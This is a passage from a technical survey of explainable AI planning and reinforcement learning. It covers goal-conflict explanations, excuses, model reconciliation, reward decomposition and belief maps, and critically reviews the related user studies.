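For a 2026 study of different interfaces, Fouilhé and colleagues built an afternoon task whose 19 goals had 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets, too many for anyone to read. They note that a single set is enough to answer a question. This is true of "Why don't we cook?", since one conflict proves that cooking does not fit. But a parent who is told only that cooking conflicts with the match may cancel the match and still have no time to cook. To change the plan, the parent needs a correction set, which resolves every conflict at once.

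A program can choose the smallest set of conflicting goals, or let users rank their goals and choose by that ranking. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, suggest another rule for users who revise their goals step by step. If the latest revision leaves no plan, the program shows only conflicts that involve a newly added goal, which limits the answer to what the user just changed. Six planning researchers who tried the tool found answers with several conflicts hard to read. One wanted to see only the goals they had insisted on, not those the plan also happened to achieve.

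A summary can sometimes replace the list of conflicts. In the card game, "you can finish only two suits" is shorter than listing four conflicts and shows that no suit is special. The 2020 paper leaves it to future work to find such patterns automatically.

### When the obstacle is not another goal

Identifying conflicts helps little when a single goal is impossible. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot that has to enter a locked room. The key is in a second locked room, whose key is in the first. The only MUS contains just the goal of entering the first room, and the only correction is to give up that goal.

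They propose to answer with an excuse, a change to the initial situation that would make a plan possible. An excuse may alter facts or add objects, but it may not alter a fact that could itself make the goal true, so it cannot simply place the robot in the room at the start. In the terms used earlier, an excuse is a counterfactual explanation. For the parent, a correction set might suggest skipping the match, while an excuse might suggest an earlier start for the match, which would make both goals possible.

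Most unsolvable tasks have many excuses, so Göbelbecker and colleagues narrow them down in three steps.

1. An acceptable excuse changes no more than it has to. Moving both keys to the robot is not acceptable, because moving either one would do.
2. A good excuse goes back to the root of the problem. "The door is locked" is a poor excuse if the robot could unlock the door once it had the key. Some excuses explain each other: if the second room were open, the robot could eventually get that room's key, and with the key it could open the room. Both then count as good.
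3. A perfect excuse is a good one with the lowest cost, where someone has assigned a cost to changing each fact.

The costs are only estimates, since the planner cannot make these changes itself. Göbelbecker and colleagues prove that deciding whether an excuse exists is about as hard as planning if the number of new objects is limited. Their method suits robots with unreliable sensors. If a household robot fails to detect a cup on the table, it gives the excuse that it could act if there were a cup, which points its owner to the fault.

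*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) instead finds waypoints that every plan would have to pass, and explains the failure by identifying one that cannot be reached. For the robot with the keys, entering the second room is such a waypoint.

### Whether conflict explanations help

In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested whether conflict explanations help people find better plans. They recruited participants online and collected 100 sessions in each of three settings, half with explanations and half without. Each wish was worth a fixed number of points. Participants chose which wishes to enforce, received a plan and repeated this for up to 30 minutes. They earned £5, plus up to £2.50 for a high score. Those in the explanation group could also ask why a plan did not satisfy a wish, or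 why there was no plan.

| Setting | Wishes | Conflicts | Effect of explanations on average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering packages | 15 | 37 | Significantly higher from minute 15 |
| A parent's afternoon | 13 | 25 | Significantly higher throughout |
| Operating a Mars rover | 14 | 102 | No significant difference |

In the rover setting, the explanation group was ahead early on but the other group caught up (p = 0.88 after 30 minutes). Eifler and colleagues suggest that the tool takes practice. Among the many participants who had already used it in another setting, the explanation group had a clearer lead, but the difference was still not significant (p = 0.40).

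The score is an objective measure, but the study has an important weakness. The researchers excluded people in the explanation group who asked no questions, which removed a quarter of first-time users. The other group could not ask questions, so it had no matching exclusion. If the people who ignored the explanations were also less motivated, excluding them would have raised the explanation group's average even if the explanations did nothing. The task also used fixed points, whereas the method is meant for situations in which people are still working out what they want.

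Participants who used the explanations rated them about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in every setting. Participants without explanations described what they would have liked to know. In about 16% of their answers, they asked for the kind of dependencies that the other group could see. In another 14%, they asked about the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to pick up. A list of conflicting goals does not explain such rules, and someone who wrongly believes that trucks cannot exchange packages may not see why the goals conflict or how a plan achieves them.

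## Explaining a plan by correcting what the user believes about the task

People sometimes reject a good plan because they are mistaken about the task. Suppose the market is closed today and the clinic has just been repainted a new colour. The delivery robot's model includes both facts, and the robot takes the 6-minute ring road because the market is closed. The user knows neither fact and expects the 4-minute drive through the market. To accept the plan, they need to learn only that the market is closed.

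In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed explaining a plan by correcting the user's beliefs until the plan makes sense to them. They objected that earlier systems explained plans using only the planner's own model, as if the user shared it. Replanning with a foil also works within the planner's model, to which Krarup and colleagues add the user's constraints. Model reconciliation leaves the planner's model unchanged and changes the user's model instead.

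### The definition

Let M^R be the planner's model of the task and M^H the user's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, or infinity if π does not work there, and C*(M) is the cost of the best plan in M. A plan π* needs explaining when

C(π*, M^R) = C*(M^R) but C(π*, M^H) > C*(M^H).

An explanation is a set of changes E that turns the user's model of the task, M^H, into a corrected model M′ = M^H + E. It is complete if C(π*, M′) = C*(M′), meaning that the agent's plan π* has the lowest possible cost in the corrected model, so no other plan looks better to the user.

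The program writes each model as a list of statements, such as "the market is open at the start" or "driving through the market requires it to be open". Each change adds or removes one statement and must bring the user's model closer to the planner's. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule a planner could deceive people with explanations that are false in its own model. The rule does not protect users from errors in the planner's model. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) acknowledge in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that a robot can only explain what it believes. If the market has reopened but the robot's model still lists it as closed, the explanation will repeat that error.

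The delivery example has two differences between the models, and therefore four possible sets of changes.

| What the user learns | Ring road in the user's model | Best plan in the user's model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 minutes | Market, 4 minutes |
| The clinic has a new colour | 6 minutes | Market, 4 minutes |
| The market is closed | 6 minutes | Ring road, 6 minutes |
| Both | 6 minutes | Ring road, 6 minutes |

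The smallest complete explanation includes only the closure. The user will still be wrong about the colour of the clinic, but that doesn't affect the route.

A named foil can make the explanation even shorter. If the user asks "why not the market?", the plan only has to work in the corrected model and take less time than the market route. Suppose the user also wrongly believes there is a 5-minute tunnel. Mentioning the closure is enough to answer the question about the market, but a complete explanation must also correct the belief about the tunnel.

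### How much to tell the user

Chakraborti and colleagues compare four kinds of explanation.

- A model patch lists every difference between the models. It is complete and easy to compute, but it can be long.
- A plan patch lists only the differences that concern actions in the plan. It is also easy to compute, but it can miss the point. In the delivery example it would be empty, because both models describe the ring-road drive in the same way.
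- A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of changes that makes the plan best in the user's model.
- A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set that also keeps the plan best if the user later learns any of the remaining differences.

In one example, a mobile robot called Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the plan for moving a block is to pick it up, tuck, drive and put it down. The user knows none of this and thinks the tucking is pointless. The minimally complete explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. But if the user later discovers that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will seem to lack a step, because they still don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

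A minimally monotonic explanation tells the user from the start that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. Nothing the user learns afterwards can make the plan look worse than an alternative. In theory, it would work equally well to explain that driving requires a tucked arm and that tucking lowers the torso, but people may prefer one pair of facts to the other. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some explanations more than others that are equivalent in theory.

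### Searching through possible models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the user's model and tries single changes, then pairs, and so on. It plans again in each changed model to check whether π* is the best plan. The first set of changes that makes π* the best plan is the smallest. To save time, the program begins with changes that affect actions in its own plan or in the plan the user expects, so it would try the closure before the paint.

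The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the other direction. The program starts from the planner's model and looks for the largest set of facts it can safely withhold, and the explanation consists of the rest. If withholding some facts makes the plan look wrong, the program can skip every larger set that includes them. On four block-stacking tasks with ten differences each, this reduced the number of models searched from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

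Chakraborti and colleagues created test cases by deleting random preconditions and effects from the user's model. For block-stacking and rover tasks with ten differences between the models, minimally complete explanations contained one to three changes and took between 12 seconds and about 2 minutes to find. Minimally monotonic explanations contained one to five changes and took between 5 minutes and just over an hour. For logistics tasks with five differences, explanations needed at least four of them, so they were little shorter than a full list.

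The time rises steeply with the number of differences. In another test, one block-stacking task took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this steep rise altogether. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that a yes-or-no version of model reconciliation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and such problems are thought to be harder than those in NP.

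A faster approximation replaces the search for the best plan with three simpler checks. The plan must work in the corrected model, the corrections must either lower the plan's cost or make the plan the user expected fail, and each action must contribute to a later action or a goal. On two logistics tasks, the approximation returned three changes although the smallest complete explanation had five, so its explanations were incomplete.

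These guarantees also assume that the user plans as well as the planner. Anyone who knows the market is closed can see that the ring road is best, but with the twelve-action warehouse plan, a user might have all the right facts and still not see why the plan is best. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing the test, for example by accepting a plan that is close to the best in the corrected model.

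### Explaining and judging a robot's route

A follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), tested the idea on people. In its scenario, a robot searches a damaged building while a human commander outside relies on a map from before the disaster.

In one experiment, 22 students played the robot, and each explained twelve plans by marking corrections on the commander's old map. Twelve students had to show that each plan worked and was the best available, and they mostly marked every difference. The other ten were also asked to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people can produce the short explanations the theory favours, but in this experiment most did so only when asked to be brief.

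*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* cites research of this kind as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural way to explain plans. The experiment only weakly supports that claim, because its instructions already required students to explain by correcting a map. The students were also more sure that corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written notes. Some compared the plan's cost with a specific alternative's.

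In the other experiment, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether the route shown on each of twelve maps was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Most participants who requested an explanation answered correctly. However, "best possible" was always the right answer after a complete explanation, so participants who simply trusted the robot would also have done well. Trust is less likely to explain the results on five maps where plan patches showed only that the route worked, which participants also generally judged correctly. No group judged the routes without access to explanations.

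Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. All the explanations were true, so the experiment did not test whether people would notice a false one.

The experiment also compared explaining a plan with choosing one that needs no explanation. The robot's best plans averaged a cost of 5.5 and 2.5 corrections. Plans that already looked best on the commander's map had a cost of 16 and needed no corrections, while compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one. Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was best on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of finding the best route. The second reason casts doubt on the assumption that users plan as well as the planner.

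### When nobody knows what the user believes

The researchers knew what their participants believed about the building because they had supplied the map. In other settings, M^H is only the planner's estimate of what the user believes. If the robot wrongly assumes that the user has heard about the closure, it won't explain why it chose the ring road.

One remedy is to consider several possible user models and find an explanation that works for all of them, which researchers call a conformant explanation. A robot that is unsure whether the user knows about the closure would mention it, but some users would then hear things they already know. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) instead represents the uncertainty as a probability distribution over what the user may believe.

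Another remedy is to learn what helps people without writing down their beliefs. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) train a simple labelling model that helps the program choose information likely to resolve a user's confusion.

Recent work on assistive robots also avoids an explicit user model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that it is too much to ask people who need a robot's help to describe everything they believe. Its explanations cover what the robot believes about its surroundings as well as whether a plan is the best one. For instance, a user may not realise that the robot does not know about a certain object.

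### Matching the user's level of detail

Some users understand a task correctly but in less detail than the planner. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) represents such a user's model as the planner's model with some facts left out. In the user's model, an action that depends on a missing fact may or may not have its usual effect. Because the user's missing facts are unknown, the program arranges the possible models in a lattice, with the planner's full model at the bottom and the vaguest model at the top. Neighbouring models differ by one fact.

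The user's foil then narrows the set of possible models. In one example, a Mars rover returns to its lander to recharge before collecting a rock sample, and the operator asks why it does not drive straight to the rock. An operator who took into account that sampling requires a battery level above 75% would not have suggested the direct route, so the program can rule out the models in which that route fails. It then looks for an explanation that works for the least detailed remaining model, because the same explanation will work for the more detailed ones. Here it only has to explain the 75% requirement and can leave out the other battery thresholds and the rover's storage limits.

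How detailed the answer is depends on the question. In a demonstration, a robot puts away groceries but leaves a jar of sugar for a person to shelve. A user who asks why the robot doesn't shelve the jar itself learns that it cannot reach the shelf. An expert who suggests gripping the jar near the bottom learns that this would cause a collision with the table.

If the user names several foils, the program needs the set of facts with the lowest total weight that rules out all of them. This problem is NP-complete, so Sreedharan and colleagues tried a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the fact that rules out the most remaining foils relative to its weight. On rover tasks with four foils, the greedy method took 49 seconds on average, compared with 204 for an exact search, and needed 11.4 changes to the user's model rather than 10.9. Revealing every missing fact would have required about 193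 changes. The researchers measured speed and length but did not test whether users found the level of detail suitable. The method assumes that the user's model is vague but never false, so it does not apply to someone who believes the closed market is open.

### Model reconciliation in logic

*A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2022) restates the problem in logic. The planner has a knowledge base KB_a, a set of logical statements about the task, and the user has another, KB_h. Let q be a claim that follows from KB_a, such as "this plan is valid" or "no plan is cheaper". An explanation is a set of statements ε ⊆ KB_a such that q also follows from KB_h after the user has updated it with ε.

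For the delivery, q could be "no plan takes less than 6 minutes" and ε could be "the market is closed". The update must also remove the user's belief that the market is open. Otherwise the knowledge base would contradict itself, and in classical logic every claim follows from a contradiction. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) deals with such contradictions and finds the smallest explanations using the relation between minimal conflicts and minimal corrections. The explanations of conflicting goals are based on the same relation.

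Vasileiou and colleagues found that their method was faster than the 2017 search when explanations were long or plans were short. It can also handle hybrid tasks, in which some quantities change continuously, and a controlled user study supported its use for these tasks. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) extends this work with a logical account of how contrastive explanations relate to updates of a user's knowledge.

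### Explaining a system with no readable model

A trained agent or a game simulator may contain no statements of preconditions and costs that a program could pass on to a user. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) therefore learn a small, readable model for each question, using the user's own concepts. They regard this as model reconciliation with an empty user model. The method needs only a way to try actions in the system and observe the results.

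1. Users list concepts that seem relevant, such as "skull on the left". The program trains a classifier to recognise each one from examples.
2. The user proposes a foil. The program runs it and finds either that an action fails or that the foil costs more than the original plan.
3. If an action fails, the program lists the concepts that are absent at that moment. It then samples nearby situations in which the action works and crosses off any concept that is absent in one of them. A concept that remains is probably a precondition.
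4. If the foil costs too much, the program finds the lowest cost it has observed for each action when certain concepts are present. It reports a set of these minimum costs that together exceed the cost of the plan.

In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the player has to jump over a skull to reach a key. If a user asks why the player doesn't just walk left, the program answers that moving left is possible only when there is no skull on the left. The researchers also imagined an attack action. If the user suggests attacking the skull, the program answers that an attack with a skull on the left costs at least 500, whereas the entire plan costs 20. If the program rules out every concept, it reports that the user's vocabulary is not enough to explain the failure.

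The program also estimates how likely its answer is to be correct. A true precondition must be present every time the action works. The method assumes that any other concept is present then only as often as it is in general. Let q be the initial probability that a concept is a precondition, and p the proportion of all sampled situations in which it is present. With a perfect classifier, after n situations in which the action worked and the concept was present, the probability is

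q / (q + (1 − q)pⁿ).

Suppose a drive through the market fails on a snowy day when the gate is shut, and the probability q that a concept matters starts at 0.5 for both "gate open" and "no snow". If the gate is open in half of all situations, three successful drives through an open gate raise the probability for "gate open" to 0.89. If 99% of situations are free of snow, three successful drives without snow raise the probability for "no snow" to only 0.51. The full calculation also allows for classifier errors, and the program drops a concept only when its probability falls below 0.01.

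In tests on *Montezuma's Revenge* and two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, the program identified the right concept for every foil. Its confidence in one answer was only 0.511, because that concept was present in most situations. If a guard is on duty whenever the gate is open, the program also cannot tell from its samples whether the drive requires the guard or the open gate. The method assumes that the agent's choices are sound given the learned model of what actions do and cost, so it would not reveal that a trained agent avoids the skull merely out of habit.

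Sreedharan and colleagues tested the explanations on 100 students in all. When an action failed, 19 out of 20 participants preferred learning which precondition was missing to learning only which action had failed. For costs, 16 out of 20 preferred an explanation that named the relevant concepts to a list of each step's cost. The reported p-value of 0.00000001 for the first result is too small, since a binomial test of 19 out of 20 gives about 0.00002, but the preference is still clear. Participants rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at only 3.47 and 3.21 out of 5 on average.

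Other participants played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push a box. Whenever they tried an impossible action, the game restarted and showed an explanation. One group learned which precondition was missing, while the other saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen an AI agent would focus on. The researchers discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those participants had not reported looking at the explanation.

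| | Missing precondition | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 25 |
| Average time to finish | 43.8 seconds | 134.2 seconds |
| Average number of steps | 35.9 | 52.6 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps). Time and steps are objective measures, but the comparison favored the precondition explanation, which gave participants the rule they needed to solve the puzzle. The saliency map highlighted the switch without showing what to do with it. Participants also played the game themselves, so the experiment measured how quickly they learned its rules rather than how well they understood an agent's choices.

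## Why a trained agent chose one action rather than another

The trained delivery agent takes the ring road because the ring road has a Q-value of 14 and the market has 13. This explanation is true and faithful to how the agent picks actions, but the user learns almost nothing from it. The agent always picks the action with the highest Q-value, so the same explanation would fit everything it does. The user cannot infer a road's travel time or collision risk from its Q-value either. A 3-minute road with the same collision risk as the market would also have a Q-value of 14, since 20 − 3 − 3 = 14.

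To explain what the number represents, some researchers split it by kind of reward or by time, while others describe the situations the agent expects or trace an action's effects through a causal graph. Among works that base explanations on expected outcomes, Saulières counts 16 that describe future states and 10 that describe future rewards.

### Splitting the Q-value by kind of reward

Designers often build a reward from several parts and add them up before the agent receives it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues keep the parts separate. In their example, a car swerves in a racing game, and a single Q-value does not show whether it is heading for the goal or avoiding a crash.

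If C is the set of reward types, the agent learns a Q-value Q_c for each type c, and these add up to the ordinary Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

To explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to a₂, the program subtracts one set of values from the other:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

Compared with the market route, the ring road scores the same on delivery, loses 2 points on time and gains 3 by avoiding collisions.

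Some agents have many more reward types. One agent that played the game Dota 2 had over ten, and a user would struggle to compare that many differences. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, made up of two short lists. Let d be the total size of the differences that count against a₁. The list of advantages, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of positive differences that add up to more than d. In the delivery example d is 2, so avoiding collisions is sufficient on its own.

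The list of disadvantages, MSX⁻, shows why every item in MSX⁺ is necessary. Let v be the sum of all the items in MSX⁺ except the smallest. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of negative differences whose total size is more than v. Suppose the delivery agent had five reward types that differed between the roads.

| Reward type | Ring road minus market |
|---|---|
| Collisions | +3 |
| Battery use | +2 |
| Noise | +0.5 |
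| Tolls | −0.5 |
| Time | −4 |

Here d is 4.5. Collisions alone are no longer sufficient, but collisions and battery use add up to 5, so they form MSX⁺. Without battery use the sum is 3, and the loss of 4 on time exceeds that, so MSX⁻ contains only time. Noise and tolls are in neither set. The user learns that safety and battery use together outweigh the longer drive, but safety alone would not.

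The differences do not explain why the agent expects collisions in the market, and Milani and colleagues note that reward-based explanations need further steps before a user can act on them. Such explanations can still show that the user misunderstood what the agent is rewarded for. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the RARE framework, which corrects these mistakes when a person and an agent work together. RARE is similar to model reconciliation, but it corrects beliefs about rewards instead of facts about the task.

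### When the parts are inaccurate

An explanation of this kind is only as accurate as the separate Q-values. An earlier training method called HRA updates each part on its own, as if the agent would always go on to do whatever is best for that part. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested HRA in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure, where the agent reaches the square below the best treasure and then keeps moving into a wall. Taking the treasure would end the game, and the Q-value for gold predicts that the agent could still go back for the gold if it stayed. The Q-value for treasure predicts that it will also collect the treasure. The agent adds these predictions together, even though it cannot follow both courses of action.

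Another method, a version of the SARSA algorithm, learns correct values for the wrong policy. During training, an agent sometimes tries random actions to explore. SARSA's values include the results of these actions, although the agent usually stops exploring once it is in use. Reducing exploration during training does not solve the problem, because the program also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects.

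Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action a⁺ that is best overall in the next state s′, and update every part on the assumption that the agent will take it:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q_c(s, a) + α(r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)).

Each part provably converges to its correct value if the program stores the values in a table and updates every entry often enough. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in the grid world a network trained this way learned values very close to the true ones.

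The parts can also help developers find mistakes that the total Q-value would hide. In a game about landing a spacecraft, Juozapaitis and colleagues discovered that the penalty for crashing had little effect on their agents' choices, even close to the ground. Almost every choice depended on shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, in this case for flying slowly and staying near the landing pad. The researchers also found large positive values for parts that could only be penalties, and traced this to the program that adjusts the network during training.

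### What people learn from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested bar charts of the separate Q-values in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, with 124 participants who had never studied computer science or taken an AI course. They built a strategy game in which an agent had to attack one of four quadrants at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted the target and then saw what the agent did. Depending on their group, they also saw the bar charts, saliency maps, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

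Participants who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Those who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The equivalent difference for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The scoring may have favoured the bars, because a quarter of the marks were for mentioning that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 46 participants who mentioned this, 36 had seen the bars, which the researchers had introduced as the AI's prediction of its future score. Some of those 36 may simply have repeated the introduction.

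The predictions are a stronger test, and the explanations did not consistently improve them. No group improved over the 14 decisions. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, every group did worse than random guessing. At three decision points, participants with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. One participant without explanations correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen. Participants with both explanations also ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The longer version of the study, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reports that the two explanations together demanded disproportionate mental effort.

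The bars also revealed a fault in the agent. It never seemed to attack its own side unless it had no other option, yet the bars showed heavy expected losses from damage to friendly units, even for attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues had trained it with SARSA, so its value estimates reflected the random attacks on friendly units that it had made while exploring. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars. The bars showed the agent's estimates accurately, but they would have misled anyone who took those estimates as facts about the game.

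### Rewards that do not split

If a chess program receives a reward only for winning, its Q-value has just one part. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods for splitting a reward either required prior knowledge of the task or made the agent perform worse. Even if an algorithm can learn a split by itself, a person may not be able to name the parts.

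The same difficulty arises when the reward is learned. Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) explains a high score by finding the human choices in the training data that most resemble the response. If the closest one is not very similar, the explanation may be inaccurate. A program can also match the response with a blend of several training examples, but different blends may match it equally well. The method assumes that every response the language model produces scores highly. Trained models sometimes produce low-scoring responses, and then explaining the score would not explain why the model chose the response.

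### Simulating the alternative

A program can also describe what would happen after each action, without mentioning rewards. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that turns the user's foil into a second policy.

1. The user asks why the agent takes the ring road rather than the market.
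2. The program adds a bonus Q_I to the agent's Q-value Q_t for the action that the user suggested, which gives Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a). At the depot, the market needs a bonus of more than 1 to overtake the ring road.
3. The program simulates the agent's policy and the foil policy for a fixed number of steps. For this it needs a model of how actions change the state, which it may have to learn.
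4. Classifiers translate the simulated states and actions into terms that the user understands, such as "in a crowd" or "delivered".
5. The program reports the consequences that occur under one policy but not the other.

The bonus shrinks as the distance d from the state the user asked about grows, in proportion to exp(−(d/σ)²). With a larger σ, the agent follows the foil for longer before returning to its usual behaviour. The agent may also depart from the foil when another action is worth more in the long run. In the planning method of Krarup and colleagues, by contrast, the foil is a constraint that the new plan must satisfy.

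This method can miss rare events. When an action can have several results, van der Waa and colleagues suggest either simulating the most likely one at each step or calculating the probabilities of many paths. The most likely drive through the market has no collision, because collisions happen only one time in ten. A comparison based on that drive would show that the market is 2 minutes faster and leave out the reason for avoiding it.

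Amitai and colleagues (2024) also show users the outcome of the rejected action, and Saulières lists their work among several that combine reward decomposition with another method. If the simulation contained no collision, reward bars would still show the expected loss of 3 points.

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for an agent crossing a grid with traps and a monster. Participants preferred explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The researchers caution that explanations of a single step may have seemed trivial because the grid was so simple. They also measured only preferences, not whether the explanations helped anyone understand the agent better.

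A later experiment casts doubt on whether contrast itself helps. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared complete explanations of a policy with explanations of how it differed from another policy that participants knew. Complete explanations generally worked better when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer. A contrastive explanation leaves out what the two policies share, but the reader has to remember the other policy. The experiment tested explanations of whole policies, so the finding may not apply to a question about a single action, where the user has already named the alternative.

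### Recording what the agent expects

A simulation shows what the agent would do now, which may differ from what it came to expect during training. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), Yau, Russell and Hadfield call these expectations the agent's intended outcomes. They argue that a program must record them during training, because it cannot always recover them afterwards.

In Yau and colleagues' proof, an agent can go to either of two places, and in each place one action earns 2 points and the other earns 1. Both opening moves have a Q-value of 2, so the value of the starting position does not show which route the agent expects to follow. The proof does not rule out watching or simulating the agent, but these reveal its behaviour rather than the expectations behind its Q-values. For example, they trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. It stopped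 drawing cards too early because it overestimated the risk of exceeding 21, and a simulation with the real odds would not show this mistaken expectation.

Their solution is to keep a second table, the belief map H, which estimates how often the agent will visit each state and take each action from then on. Whenever the program updates a Q-value, it makes the matching update to the map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1_{s,a} + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)),

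where a* is the best action in the next state s′, and 1_{s,a} adds one visit to the current state and action. If both tables start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly the Q-value at every stage of training. The delivery example works as follows.

| Event | Reward | Expected number after choosing the market | Expected number after choosing the ring road |
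|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the market | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Drive along the ring road | −6 | 0 | 1 |
| Collision | −30 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Delivery | +20 | 1 | 1 |
| Q-value | | 13 | 14 |

The collision needs its own row because the method requires a fixed reward for each state and action. Yau and colleagues similarly added separate states to blackjack for winning, drawing, losing and going bust.

Subtracting one action's map from another's answers a contrastive question. In a game where a taxi collects a passenger, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different routes that were equally good. At another point in the game, they showed that the second-best action would leave the taxi where it was.

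The maps grow quickly because every state-action pair needs its own. The taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, so it has 3,000 pairs and up to 9 million entries. A neural network can estimate the maps instead, but it starts from random values, so the guarantee no longer holds. Yau and colleagues warn that people could then attribute the wrong intention to an agent and hold the wrong party accountable for an accident. They suggest building maps over concepts that people recognise, such as a pinned piece in chess, which would also make the maps smaller.

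An agent can expect an outcome without intending it in the ordinary sense. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a stricter test. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. If the market route were guaranteed to be free of collisions, it would be worth 16 and the agent would no longer prefer the ring road, so the agent intended to avoid a collision. If the market route were guaranteed to take 6 minutes, it would be worth only 11 and the agent would still prefer the ring road. The long drive was therefore a side effect, although the belief map includes it alongside the safe arrival.

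### Splitting the reward by time

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by when the agent expects each reward. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The discount factor is 0.95, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%.

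| Route | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The table shows that both routes earn 4 points and that the drone chooses the coins because they come sooner. Someone who saw only the Q-values might conclude that the coins are worth more than the chest.

To produce such a table, the agent's network needs an output for each of the next N rewards and one more for all later rewards. Training fits the first output to the reward the agent receives, and each later output to the prediction one place earlier in the next state's list. The outputs add up to the Q-value, so the agent can choose actions as before. For long tasks, each output can cover several steps, for example 30 steps in six groups of five. Towers and colleagues report retraining existing agents for Atari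 video games this way with little loss of performance.

Timing does not reveal the source of a reward. If the risk of a collision is the same in each of the 4 minutes in the market, the delivery agent expects to lose 1.75 points per minute there and 1 point per minute on the ring road. The user would see that the agent expects to lose more points per minute in the market, but not that collisions are the reason. An expected loss of 0.75 points could also be a certain loss of that size or a small chance of a larger one, and the method can report the agent's confidence in a reward only in particular environments. Towers and colleagues suggest combining their method with a split by kind of reward in future work.

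### Reading answers off a causal graph

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, explain an action by its effects on the world. A designer first draws a graph of the variables in the task, labelling each arrow with the action through which one variable affects another. The arrows eventually lead to variables that represent the agent's goals. They used a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. In their graph, building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which lets the agent train more units, which can destroy enemy units and buildings.

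During training, the program uses the agent's recorded experience to fit equations for the size of these effects. It can then answer two kinds of question.

- For "Why build a supply depot?", it follows the arrows from the action to the goals. To keep the answer short, it reports the immediate effect, the goals and the variables just before them, and leaves out anything in between.
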